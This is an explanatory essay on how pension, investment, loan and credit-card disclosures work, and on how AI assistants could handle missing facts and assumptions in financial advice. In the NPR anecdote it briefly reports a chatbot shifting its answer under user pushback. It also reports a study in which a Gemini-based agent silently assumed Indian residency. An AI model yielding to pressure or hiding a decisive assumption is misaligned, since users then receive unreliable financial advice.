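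The Association of Consulting Actuaries supported the aim of consistency but called the plan for growth rates "radical", according to Actuarial Post's *Concerns over FRCs radical proposals*. Volatility is also an imperfect guide to growth. Some respondents to a later consultation told the FRC that funds of index-linked gilts (British government bonds whose payments rise with inflation) can fall into the group with the highest growth rate. A saver who moves into such a fund for safety may therefore see her projected pension go up.

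The official rates also change. *UK pensions headlines* (Bowman, Mayes and Cotton, 2023) describes an FRC proposal to raise the rates for groups 1 to 3 by one percentage point. The FRC adopted it for the following tax year, which raised the 20-year projection for a £50,000 pot in group 3 from about £81,000 to £98,000, though the saver had done nothing. The FRC has since proposed further increases for some groups and will publish its decision by 15 February 2027, according to its *Actuarial Standard Technical Memorandum*. When an assistant's answer changes over time, the assistant should tell the user how much of the difference comes from changes in its own assumptions.

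The FCA has separate projection rules, in COBS 13, for people buying a pension or asking for an illustration. These have traditionally used three growth rates, capped at 2%, 5% and 8% for pensions. When the FRC set its rate for group 3 at 6%, it acknowledged that this was above the FCA's 5% cap on the middle rate. The same saver could therefore receive two different projections of the same fund, both following official rules. The FCA's three rates show a range, while the annual statement gives a single figure.

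That single figure also depends on assumptions about how she will use her pension savings. The provider must assume that she takes no lump sum and buys an annuity, a guaranteed income for life. Unless the law requires otherwise, this annuity does not rise with prices, and after a five-year guarantee period it leaves nothing to a surviving spouse. Many savers make none of these choices. Professional Pensions' *FRC launches reviews into pension illustration assumptions* (2026) reported that the FRC launched two reviews of its illustration standards in November 2026, one of which considers how to illustrate retirement incomes other than an immediate annuity.

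The FRC guards against false precision by making providers round down to three significant figures, so £6,847 a year becomes £6,840. But moving a fund up one volatility group raises the 20-year projection by a fifth or more, so "about £7,000" would better reflect the uncertainty.

### The American lifetime income illustration

Since September 2021, a US Department of Labor rule has required workplace retirement plans such as 401(k)s to show savers, at least once a year, what monthly income their current balance would buy. The plan does not forecast growth. It assumes that the saver stops contributing, buys an annuity now, and is 67, or her real age if she is older. The interest rate is based on the yield on ten-year US government bonds.

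The 401(k) statement shows every saver, married or single, two incomes. One lasts only for the saver's life, and the other continues in full to a surviving spouse, who is assumed to be the same age. For the woman who hopes to retire at 62, this is better than the British approach, because she can see how much income she would give up to protect her husband. But the age the statement assumes for her is misleading. If all her $600,000 were in a 401(k), it would show the income that money could buy a 67-year-old, which is more than it could buy her at 62.

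The method is also unhelpful to young savers. The figure is easy to verify because the department avoided a forecast, but a 30-year-old with $20,000 would see an income of little more than $100 a month, since the calculation leaves out 37 years of growth and contributions.

Plans that follow the prescribed assumptions and use the department's model wording are protected from liability for the figures. This protection probably encourages compliance, but it also gives plans little reason to replace the assumed age of 67 with the saver's intended retirement age.

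### Investment scenarios

The EU's PRIIPs regulation requires a short key information document for funds and other packaged investments. The document usually shows what €10,000 might become in four scenarios: stress, unfavourable, moderate and favourable. When the requirement took effect in 2018, firms based the scenarios on the previous five years of returns. Markets had risen strongly in those years, so many documents projected implausibly large gains, and some showed a profit even in the unfavourable scenario.

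In January 2023, the EU changed the method for calculating performance scenarios. For most funds, firms now look back over at least ten years and use the worst, middle and best results over the recommended holding period, while the stress scenario still comes from a statistical model. This is an improvement, but ten years is a short record. A decade contains dozens of five-year periods, but only two that don't overlap, so the "unfavourable" result may come from a fairly good decade. The document also doesn't give the probability of each scenario, and a buyer could easily mistake the "moderate" scenario for a forecast.

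In 2022 Britain's FCA replaced the scenarios with a written description of what affects performance, and in December 2025 it published final rules for a new regime covering "consumer composite investments". Firms could adopt it from April 2026 and must do so by June 2027. Its product summary covers costs, risk and past performance. Past returns are facts, but buyers must now make their own forecasts, and many will assume the past trend will continue. An AI assistant can't tell someone whether they can retire at 62 without making a forecast.

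American brokers face a general ban on projecting investment performance to the public, with a few exceptions. One of them, in FINRA's *2214. Requirements for the Use of Investment Analysis Tools*, comes closest to a rule for AI advisers. It covers interactive tools that use simulations to present the likelihood of different investment outcomes. A broker that offers one must

- describe its criteria and method, including its limitations and key assumptions
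- explain that results may vary with each use and over time
- disclose whether it favours certain securities, and why
- display a fixed warning that the projections are hypothetical and guarantee nothing.

A simple calculator falls outside this rule because, as the SEC explains, a separate exception covers tools that work out the result of assumed returns and tax rates without predicting how likely those are. "If your savings grow 3% faster than prices, they will last until you are nearly 97" is that kind of arithmetic. "You have an 80% chance of reaching 95" is a claim about likelihood, and a broker's tool that produced it from simulated investment returns would need the disclosures. The rule doesn't bind ChatGPT's developer, which is not a FINRA member, but any assistant would do well to observe the distinction.

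The rule's weakness is that it does not require brokers to say which key assumption matters most. A broker could comply by listing 20 assumptions, with the expected return fourteenth.

In October 2026 the SEC approved another exception to the ban, allowing brokers to publish projected performance and target returns. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, sets out the conditions. A broker must have policies to keep projections relevant to the audience's likely finances and objectives, explain the assumptions, risks and limitations, and keep a record of each projection's source. FINRA generally does not permit such projections in material for the general public.

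During the consultation, FINRA dropped a requirement that firms have a reasonable basis for their assumptions. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complained that the change "strips virtually all of these safeguards". That is overstated, since brokers must still disclose their assumptions, but the requirement was important because few readers can judge whether an assumption such as 11% growth is reasonable. State regulators had wanted brokers to make sure that retail investors who receive projections have the expertise to understand the projections' limits, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light on Projecting Investment Performance*.

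### The credit card payoff table

Since 2010, the Credit CARD Act of 2009 has required American credit card statements to warn customers that paying only the minimum costs more in interest and takes longer to pay off the balance. A table beside the warning shows how long the minimum payment would take to clear the balance and the total cost. In most cases, it also shows the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months and how much the customer would save compared with paying the minimum. Issuers round payoff times of two years or more to whole years, such as "about 11 years."

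The table assumes that the customer makes no new charges, and the statement discloses this in the heading above the payments. For someone who owes $3,000 at 22% interest, the 36-month payment is about $115. If she pays that every month but also charges $100 of groceries, she will owe about $5,000 after three years instead of nothing. The card issuer knows that she spent $100 last month, but the law doesn't require it to redo the calculation with that figure. An assistant with access to her transactions could do so immediately.

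### Whether these disclosures change decisions

The payoff table has had very little effect on what people pay. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used data on 160 million card accounts to compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover. The share of accounts paying the amount that would clear the balance in 36 months rose by roughly half a percentage point, and overall payments did not detectably change. *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards* (Keys and Wang, 2019) found that 29% of accounts regularly paid at or near the minimum, and that fewer than 1% adopted the suggested alternative.

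The table may even backfire. *Dual payoff scenario warnings on credit card statements elicit suboptimal payoff decisions* (Hershfield and Roese, 2015) reports experiments with hypothetical card bills in which showing both scenarios could lead people to choose lower payments, apparently because they took the 36-month figure as a recommendation. Someone able to pay $400 a month might settle for $115. The law offers 36 months as an illustration, but a single alternative looks like advice. An assistant that mentions only one example payment runs the same risk.

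Disclosure worked better in a trial with payday borrowers. For *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, Bertrand and Morse (2011) had an American lender's shops show customers how fees add up in dollars as they renew a loan, which cut later borrowing by about 11%. The customers saw the figures as they took out a loan, whereas many cardholders pay automatically and never open the statement. People who ask an assistant about their debts are already paying attention, so disclosure may work better in a conversation than it did in the card studies.

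The FCA has tested how well people use cost information when they do look at it. Sheth, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Disclosure Trade-off*, gave 14,766 British adults three pairs of imaginary loans and paid a bonus for identifying the loan that would cost less to repay in total. Everyone saw the amount borrowed and the length of the loan, and the researchers randomly varied what else they saw. Most groups saw the annual percentage rate (APR), a standard yearly rate that combines interest and compulsory charges, alone or with other information.

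Most people given only the APR followed the rule that a lower APR means a lower total cost, and about 61% chose the lower-APR loan in all three pairs. The rule worked for two of the pairs, but in the third the loan with the higher APR was cheaper because its term was shorter. The table shows how each addition changed the share of correct answers.

| What participants saw | Same length, lower APR cheaper | Different lengths, lower APR cheaper | Different lengths, higher APR cheaper |
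|---|---|---|---|
| APR only | Over 80% correct | Over 80% correct | 17% correct |
| APR and total repayable | +4 points | +7 points | +53 points |
| APR and an explanation that length affects cost | No clear effect | −3 points | No clear effect |
| APR and repayment per £1 borrowed | No clear effect | −3 points | +35 points |
| APR for one loan, amounts in pounds for the other | −40 points | −15 points | +31 points |

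The explanation raised the share of people who could define APR by seven percentage points, but it did not make them better at finding the cheaper loan. Showing the total in pounds improved people's choices without clearly improving their understanding. An assistant that has only a few lines for a disclosure should probably use them for the result of a calculation before explaining the concept. Even so, a quarter of those who saw the exact totals named the lower-APR loan as cheaper in the third pair.

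Another group saw the monthly payment as well as the total. They were no more accurate than people who saw only the APR and the total, but they were six points more confident about the third pair. Feeling well informed is therefore weak evidence that a disclosure has worked.

The loans were imaginary, and the researchers told participants to assume they could afford the payments. The experiment also left out credit cards, so it can't show whether a better payoff table would work.

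### Standard wording or wording fitted to the person

The FCA is now reconsidering its rules on loan advertising, and its *CP26/15*, a consultation that closed in June 2026, asks whether to change the requirement to show APRs. *Rethinking financial promotions* (2026), from the lenders' trade body Responsible Finance, argues that APR isn't working. It cites research by Plain Numbers and ClearScore in which removing APR and the representative example nearly tripled comprehension. But according to Sheth and colleagues, the version without APR also explained the cost in plain sentences, while the other version listed several measures with no explanation. The plain sentences may account for much of the gain.

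In the experiment, accuracy on the easiest pair fell by 40 points when one loan had an APR and the other had amounts in pounds. An assistant could cause the same confusion by copying each lender's preferred figure into its answer, so it should convert both loans to the same measures before comparing them.

The Centre for Responsible Credit's *Credit advertising and the FCA* recommends keeping APR and adding the total repayable, which fits the evidence better than dropping APR. It also points out that short loans place a heavy burden on a tight household budget. Suppose a woman can borrow £1,000 over six months at 40% APR or over two years at 20%. The shorter loan costs less in total, about £1,102 compared with £1,202, but its payments are £184 a month, compared with £50 for the longer loan. If she has only £100 a month to spare, she can't afford the shorter loan.

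Standard figures let a borrower compare two loans, but they can't show which one she should take, because regulators don't know how much money she has left at the end of the month. An assistant can ask her, then show the APR and the total for both loans. If she has £100 a month to spare, it can tell her that it recommends the longer loan for that reason, and that the shorter one would be better if she could pay £184 a month.

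## When to ask, when to assume and when to give more than one answer

An assistant can choose between two loans for a borrower by asking how much she can spare each month. But a simple request for help with debt could prompt thirty questions, from her tax bracket to the state of her car, and most people would give up well before the end. For each missing fact, the assistant should consider whether a plausible answer would change the recommendation, whether the user can answer, and how much harm a wrong guess could do.

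### A rule for each missing fact

- *Ask* if the user can answer and the answer could change the recommendation.
- *Assume*, and say so, if the fact hardly matters.
- *Branch*, meaning give a separate answer for each case, if the fact matters but the user cannot or will not supply it.
- *Decline* to make a firm recommendation, or refer the person to someone who can help, if the fact is still missing and a wrong guess could do serious and lasting harm.

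| | Buying a home | Retiring at 62 | Paying off debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | How long the buyer expects to stay | Whether her husband's pension continues after his death | The interest rate on each debt |
| Assume | The price of a removal van | A $12 monthly bank fee | The day of the month she pays |
| Branch | Mortgage rates in five years | Whether she lives to 85 or 95 | The rate on a loan she hasn't applied for |
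| Decline | The condition of the house, if she plans to skip the inspection | What a guaranteed pension promises, if she plans to swap it for cash | Whether her income is secure, if she plans to borrow against her home |

Britain already applies a version of the last rule to investment firms, which must not make a personal recommendation without the information they need.

Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, got conflicting advice from a chatbot that followed no such rule. She told it that her husband was joining her firm and asked how they should structure the business. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, an NPR story, the chatbot stated confidently that she needed an S corporation, whose profits are taxed on the owners' own returns. After Harrison kept prodding and adding information, it recommended a limited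 liability company (LLC) instead. She said that without her own background knowledge she would have come away with the wrong answer.

An LLC is a legal form that can choose to be taxed as an S corporation, so the two options are not mutually exclusive. A better first reply would have included this point and questions about the firm's profits and current legal form. Harrison's persistence may also have affected the answer, since chatbots tend to change their answers when users push back. If the reply had identified the fact that changed the answer, she could have told whether new information or her persistence was responsible.

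Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026), in *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, propose a similar rule for questions about Indian mutual funds, but they put giving more than one answer ahead of asking. Their assistant would use any information it has about the investor. If something important is missing, it would state the basis of its answer and give the main alternatives. It would ask only if it had no basis for answering. One fund in their study returned 14.72% a year to people who bought it directly and 13.97% to people who bought it through a distributor. An assistant can give both figures in one line, which is quicker than asking how the investor bought the fund.

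They are right about cases like that one, but branching quickly becomes impractical. Five unknown yes-or-no facts produce 32 cases, and few people will read 32 answers to find their own. An assistant should probably branch when a single fact splits the answer into two or three short cases, and ask when several facts are missing.

### A debt consolidation case

Suppose a woman owes $15,000 on credit cards at 22% and pays $450 a month. She asks an assistant whether to replace the cards with a five-year loan. The lender charges a 5% fee and adds it to the loan, so she would borrow $15,750.

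In the first month the cards charge $275 in interest, so only $175 of her payment reduces the debt. If *B* is the balance, *P* the monthly payment and *r* the monthly interest rate, the number of months she needs is

−ln(1 − *rB*/*P*) / ln(1 + *r*)

With a balance of $15,000, a payment of $450 and a monthly rate of 22%/12, this comes to 52 months and about $23,400 in all. For the loan, the monthly payment on an amount *L* over 60 months is

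*rL* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−60)

The table gives the results at four loan rates. Its last column shows what she would pay if she took the loan but kept paying $450 a month, assuming the lender charges no penalty for early repayment.

| Option | Required monthly payment | Total over five years | Total if she pays $450 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cards at 22% | – | – | $23,400 |
| Loan at 12% | $350 | $21,000 | $19,500 |
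| Loan at 16.8% | $390 | $23,400 | $21,800 |
| Loan at 18% | $400 | $24,000 | $22,500 |
| Loan at 20% | $417 | $25,000 | $23,800 |

At 12%, the loan saves her about $2,400 compared with the cards, and at 20% it costs her about $1,600 more. The break-even rate is about 16.8%. The rate a lender offers her is therefore a decisive assumption, and a reply that recommends consolidation without mentioning it is a guess.

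The last column shows a second assumption. The five-year totals assume she pays less each month than she does now, and the extra months of interest use up part of the saving. If she keeps paying $450, the break-even rate rises to about 19.4%. At 18%, the loan costs her $600 more than the cards if she makes only the required payments, but $900 less if she keeps paying $450. An assistant should tell her this because she can choose how much to pay each month.

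Published averages are a poor guide to her rate. The Federal Reserve's *G.19 Consumer Credit* (2026) puts the average rate on two-year personal loans from banks at 11.86% in May 2026, compared with 22.15% on card accounts that were charged interest. An assistant that assumed she would get the average rate would recommend the loan. But the average is based on each bank's most common rate, and someone with $15,000 in card debt may not be offered that rate. Her loan would also run for five years instead of two.

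If she already has an offer, the assistant should ask for the rate. If she hasn't applied, she won't know it, so the assistant should give an answer for each range of rates: "Take the loan if the rate is below about 16.8%, and keep paying the cards if it is above 19.4%. In between, take it only if you will keep paying $450 a month." It can add that many American lenders will quote a rate after a soft credit check, which does not affect her credit score.

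### What a question is worth

Decision theorists measure how much a question matters by its value of information, which is how much better a result someone can expect if they learn the answer before deciding than if they decide now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to AI agents. For each possible question, the agent considers the possible answers, works out the best decision after each one, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts the expected result of acting immediately, and asks only if the difference outweighs the time and effort the question takes.

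In the debt case, for example, suppose the assistant thinks 12% and 20% are equally likely, and that she would make only the required payments.

1. If she decides now, the loan costs an average of $23,000 and the cards cost $23,400, so the loan wins narrowly.
2. If she learns the rate first, she takes the loan at 12% and pays $21,000, or keeps the cards at 20% and pays $23,400. The average is $22,200.
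3. The question is worth the difference, $800.

Answering takes her a minute or two, so the assistant should ask.

Now suppose the only plausible rates are 10% and 14%. The loan would cost about $20,100 at 10% or $22,000 at 14%, both well below $23,400. She should take the loan either way, so asking her for the rate would not change the advice. An assistant can assume 12%, say so, and give the total as "about $20,000 to $22,000".

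A question can also be worth asking when the answer is nearly always the same. If there is a 2% chance that a wrong guess will cost her $50,000, a question that would catch the mistake is worth $1,000, which is more than the question about the rate. Taking the size of the loss into account is the main advantage over the simpler method of asking whenever the model's confidence falls below some threshold, because a model that is 98% confident would pass most thresholds however large the loss might be.

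Dong and colleagues tested the approach with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses the same comparison to describe an agent that asks if and only if asking is worth more than acting at once, after accounting for the burden of asking.

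The method depends on accurate probabilities and values. In these tests, the language model estimated the probabilities and the researchers set the values, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly guessed animal. Nobody can put a comparable number on what a home is worth to a family. A good average result also does little for the one household in fifty that takes the loss. The rule therefore has the assistant decline when a wrong guess could do lasting harm, even if the expected value favours going ahead.

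### Facts that override the sum

A borrower may not think to mention some facts that matter more than the loan rate. Much of what follows draws on guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator.

The assistant should ask whether the loan is secured by her home before it compares any totals. If she doesn't know, it should tell her to find out before she signs. Loans secured by a home are often cheaper, and at 9% with the same fee she would pay about $19,600, a saving of $3,800. But CFPB's *What do I need to know about consolidating my credit card debt?* calls consolidating card debt with a home equity loan risky, because a borrower who can't repay may lose the house. If she falls behind on a card, the bank may sue her and her credit score will suffer, but she has not pledged her house to the bank.

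She may also keep spending on the cards. The calculation assumes no new charges, as does the payoff table on her card statement, but a loan that clears her cards frees $15,000 of credit. If she then borrows another $100 a month on them, she will owe at least $6,000 when the loan ends. The CFPB suggests first finding out why someone is in debt, since a new loan probably won't help a person who spends more than she earns. An assistant that can't see her transactions can ask whether her card balance has been rising or falling over the past year.

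When a user writes "I have $15,000 of debt", the assistant should ask what kinds of debt make up the total, because some may carry protections that a new loan would remove. Federal student loans offer payments tied to income and, for some borrowers, eventual forgiveness. A borrower who pays them off with a private loan loses both. Members of the armed forces can have the interest on debts from before their service capped at 6%. Hospital bills often carry no interest.

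The most important question may be whether she can afford the payments. If she can manage only $300 a month, the cards will take more than 11 years to clear and cost about $41,000, and she can't afford even the 12% loan, at $350 a month. Comparing interest rates won't help her, so the assistant should say near the top of its reply that she needs debt advice and name somewhere to get it. The CFPB recommends non-profit credit counsellors, who can help her for free. In Britain, MoneyHelper, a public guidance service, has a tool for finding a debt adviser.

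Telling someone in debt to "seek professional help" is too vague, because they could easily find a debt settlement firm first. According to the CFPB, many companies that advertise consolidation are really debt settlement firms, which may charge fees up front and persuade people to stop paying their creditors.

### How to list the assumptions

After asking its questions, the assistant should list three to five of its remaining assumptions beneath the recommendation, with the most decisive first. A longer list is more complete, but a user who has to read 15 lines may miss the one that is wrong. For each assumption, the assistant should say whether the user provided it or the assistant looked it up or guessed it, and what would change if it were wrong.

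For the woman with the cards, the assistant might recommend the loan and add this list:

| | I have assumed that | Source | If this is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lender will offer you about 12% | Guessed, from the average for bank loans in May 2026 | Above 16.8%, the loan saves money only if you pay more than the minimum |
| 2 | The loan is not secured on your home | Guessed | Don't take it on the strength of this calculation |
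| 3 | You will stop borrowing on the cards | Guessed | Deal with the monthly shortfall first |
| 4 | You can keep paying $450 a month | Told | If you can't manage $350, speak to a credit counsellor before borrowing |
| 5 | The fee is 5% | Guessed | With no fee, the loan wins up to about 19%, even on the minimum payments |

Because the lines are numbered, she can reply "2 is wrong" without explaining herself, and the assistant can then redo the sum. The labels let her skim lines marked "told", where she would notice if the assistant had misread her, and focus on lines marked "guessed". The first three lines here are all guesses, which is a sign that the recommendation is provisional.

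The first line also shows why an assistant should use the label "looked up" carefully. The assistant did look up the average, but applying it to her was a guess. Labelling the 12% "looked up" would have made that guess seem to come from the Federal Reserve.

When an assistant gives answers for more than one case, it has to choose which to put first. Yadav and colleagues gave 11 current models the past unit prices of both versions of a fund and asked for its three-year return, which the models had to calculate. Of 145 answers that showed both returns, 130 led with whichever version came first in the data. The researchers did not test whether readers act on the first figure, but some probably do. An assistant should lead with the case that best fits what it knows about the user, and say why.

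### Whether models ask

Language models have mostly answered without asking. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed details from 250 complete requests that people had made to a commercial assistant. One version left the user's goal unclear, and another also left out most of the details. The table shows how often three leading models of early 2026 responded with a question.

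| Model | Goal unclear | Goal and details missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones, so Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards direct answers. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found evidence for that in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified around 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the same questions, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5% of the time.

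Financial questions seem to follow the same pattern. *FinInteract* (2026) tests models on 173 ambiguous questions about company filings, in English and Chinese. Yadav and colleagues describe its main finding as a failure of interaction, not of financial knowledge. In their own study, they removed an investor's country of residence from his profile and asked an agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro how much he would receive from selling a fund. Indian funds withhold tax from investors who live abroad. In all 20 runs, the agent gave the figure for an Indian resident without disclosing that assumption.

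Newer models do better, though unevenly. When the user's residence was in a profile that the models could choose to open, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up unprompted and answered correctly every time. In another part of the study, a search tool returned a figure that was not quite the one the user wanted, such as the growth in a fund category's assets instead of the money people had paid in. GPT-6.1 Sol usually pointed out the mismatch or asked the user, but it answered wrongly in 38 of 126 cases (30%). The other seven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, were wrong in 69% to 90% of cases. Yadav and colleagues designed these tests to find out how such errors arise, so the figures don't show how often the errors occur in ordinary use.

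### What questions cost

Simply instructing a model to ask more questions makes it ask indiscriminately. When Zhang and colleagues gave such an instruction to an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, the share of vague requests that led to a question rose from about 2% to between 38% and 47%, but the model also questioned 43% of requests that were already complete. Yadav and colleagues had a similar result when they told a small model to check whether its data matched the question. Wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but questions to the user rose from 1 to 33, and plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none.

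Training a model when to ask questions works better than instructing it. Zhang and colleagues rewarded the same Qwen model for questions that drew out missing information and led to a better final answer. After training, the model asked questions in response to 88% to 91% of the vague requests and only 5% of the complete ones. However, the users were simulated and answered every relevant question, while real people get bored or don't know the answer.

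A less obvious drawback of asking questions is that people then check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a car. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement printed beside the chat, such as a limit on the rent.

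| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They were also most likely to miss a mistake in the part of the decision they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake there, compared with 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. Seeing that the assistant had followed their stated preference seems to have persuaded them that the rest of the paragraph was right too. The recommendations were also better tailored after questions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from being asked and how much from getting what they asked for.

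The mistakes in this experiment were fairly easy to catch, since people could compare the answer with a short list of requirements. In a pilot with 21 participants, six spotted a broken requirement and only one spotted a factual error. Someone who has just told an assistant her loan rate may not bother to check whether it remembered the fee. Assistants should still ask questions, because a recommendation based on her actual rate is much more likely to be right. But they should ask only questions that could change the advice, and show the list of assumptions even after a long conversation. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether such a list would restore the lost scrutiny.

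### Remembered and linked data

Linked accounts and stored memories reduce the number of questions an assistant needs to ask, but the information they supply can be wrong. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's finance feature may count transfers, reimbursements and credit card payments as spending. In the debt case, the assistant could then treat the woman's $450 payment as another household expense and conclude that she can't afford the loan that would replace it. Credit reports in ChatGPT update monthly and show the balance a lender last reported, so a recent payment may be missing. If a bank connection fails, ChatGPT may keep showing data from the last successful update.

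A missing figure can lead to worse advice than an old one. If a bank leaves out a card's interest rate, an assistant might use the national average, which was 22.36% in August 2026 according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Credit*. Based on that average, the assistant would tell her to turn down the 20% loan. But if her cards charge 28%, clearing them at $450 a month will cost about $29,300, and even that loan would save her more than $4,000. The assistant should ask her for the true rate, since she can read it off her statement.

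When Su and Cardie gave their models background passages along with each question, the models asked for clarification even less often, including when the question was still ambiguous. This suggests that linked data, such as two years of bank transactions, could also make a financial assistant less likely to ask, although nobody has shown this.

Stored memories are harder to keep current when a user only implies that her life has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implicitly invalidates an earlier one. For example, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up the utilities in a new flat in Portland. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the standard models, passed 55% of the tests, and GPT-5.4 passed 16%.

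The models did worst when the user's question contained the outdated fact. In the simpler scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of outdated facts when asked about them directly, but it challenged only 30% of questions that were based on them. Suppose the woman mentions in May that her employer has cut her hours, and in June asks, "Since I'm paying $450 a month, when will I be debt-free?" A model that fails in this way will answer "in about four years" without asking whether she can still pay $450.

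Chao and colleagues had the system review its old memories whenever new information arrived and mark each one as current, outdated or uncertain. This raised accuracy from 9% to 68% with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. An assistant that remembers financial facts should do something similar and store the date with each fact. Its list of assumptions should then label a remembered fact "told in March" instead of "told". If the fact is decisive, the assistant should confirm it before giving the recommendation: "In March you were paying $450 a month. Is that still right?"

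## Finding the assumption that would change the recommendation

To list its most decisive assumptions first, an assistant has to work out which ones they are. It can do this with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to a calculation and recording how the answer moves. The debt consolidation table was a small example, since it tried four loan rates to find where the loan stopped saving money. The full method has seven steps:

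1. Name the options and the outcome to compare, such as the yearly cost of renting and of buying.
2. Write the formula that produces the outcome.
3. Set a plausible range for each input, and note where the range comes from.
4. Vary one input at a time, leaving the others at their starting values.
5. Rank the inputs by how far they move the outcome.
6. Find the break-even value of each input, where the two options come out equal and the recommendation flips.
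7. Vary several inputs together.

British officials use the same steps to appraise public spending. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) works through an invented project worth £582,000 more to society than it costs. If equipment costs 40% more than forecast, the net benefit is still £432,000. It would fall to zero only if equipment cost about two and a half times the forecast, so the equipment forecast is not decisive. HM Treasury calls a break-even value a "switching value" and suggests finding it by trial and error in a spreadsheet or by rearranging the formula.

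### A rent-or-buy calculation

Suppose a woman who rents a house for $2,200 a month, or $26,400 a year, asks an assistant whether to buy a similar one for $400,000. A simplified yearly cost of owning is

*C* = *P*(*m*·*i* + (1 − *m*)·*r* + *t* + *d* − *g*) + *P*·*k*/*N*

where *C* is the cost of owning for a year and the other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Contribution to *C* |
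|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | Price of the house | $400,000 | – |
| *m* | Share of the price she borrows | 80% | – |
| *i* | Mortgage interest rate | 6.5% | +$20,800 |
| *r* | Return her deposit would have earned as savings | 5% | +$4,000 |
| *t* | Property tax, as a share of the price | 1.2% | +$4,800 |
| *d* | Maintenance, as a share of the price | 1% | +$4,000 |
| *g* | Yearly growth in the house's price | 3% | −$12,000 |
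| *k* | Costs of buying and selling, as a share of the price | 9% | +$5,100, spread over *N* |
| *N* | Years she stays | 7 | – |

Owning costs about $26,700 a year, so renting is about $340 cheaper. Economists call *C* the user cost of housing. In *Assessing High House Prices*, Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai (2005) calculated yearly costs of this kind for 46 American metropolitan areas to judge whether houses there were overvalued.

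Next, the assistant chooses the ranges. For the mortgage rate, it can use the range from the past year. According to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026), the average 30-year rate moved between 5.98% and 7.4% during 2026 and stood at 7.21% in early December. The 6.5% in the example is therefore a good offer by current standards. At 7.21%, renting would be better by about $2,600.

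A range for price growth is harder to choose. *The housing market may shift in 2027* (Revell, 2026) reports that the property website Realtor.com expects American house prices to rise 1.2% in 2027. *Home price growth forecast to slow to 0.9% by next year* (Once, 2026) reports that the data company Cotality expects growth to slow to 0.9%. These forecasts cover about a year, but *g* is an average over seven. If prices rise 1.2% in the first year, they need to rise about 3.4% in each of the other six for buying to break even. Past growth is not a much better guide. Prices have risen year on year in every quarter since the start of 2012, according to FHFA's *U.S. House Prices Rise 1.8 Percent Year over Year* (2026), so a range taken from that period would include no national fall, although prices fell for years before it. The range of 1% to 5% below is a judgement, and an assistant should label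 it as one.

| Input | Range tried | Source of the range | Yearly cost of owning | Swing | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price growth | 1% to 5% | Judgement, with forecasts near the low end | $34,700 to $18,700 | $16,000 | 3.1% |
| Length of stay | 3 to 12 years | Judgement, until she says | $33,600 to $24,600 | $9,000 | 7.5 years |
| Maintenance | 0.5% to 2% | Judgement, until an inspection | $24,700 to $30,700 | $6,000 | 0.9% |
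| Mortgage rate | 6.0% to 7.4% | Weekly averages in 2026 | $25,100 to $29,600 | $4,500 | 6.4% |
| Return on savings | 4% to 7% | Judgement, around a 5.1% yield on ten-year government bonds | $25,900 to $28,300 | $2,400 | 4.6% |
| Buying and selling costs | 7% to 10% | Judgement, until she has quotes | $25,600 to $27,300 | $1,700 | 8.4% |
| Property tax | 1.1% to 1.3% | Judgement, until she has the tax bill | $26,300 to $27,100 | $800 | 1.1% |

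Every break-even value lies inside its range, so all seven assumptions are decisive by the definition used so far. That happens whenever two options are nearly level, and giving her seven warnings would be unhelpful. If property tax turns out to be 1.1%, for example, buying is cheaper by $57 a year, which is too little to justify moving house. The assistant can instead ask which inputs could make the other option better by an amount she would care about. Only the top four could make buying cheaper by more than $1,000 a year, so the assistant should show her those.

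The price is also worth mentioning because she can negotiate it. At about $395,000, buying would cost the same as renting, so a discount of just over 1% would eliminate renting's advantage.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only one year, so its largest omission is probably the growth in her rent. If her rent rises 3%, it will reach about $27,200 in the second year, already more than the first-year cost of owning. The interest rate on a fixed-rate mortgage can't go up each year the way her rent can.

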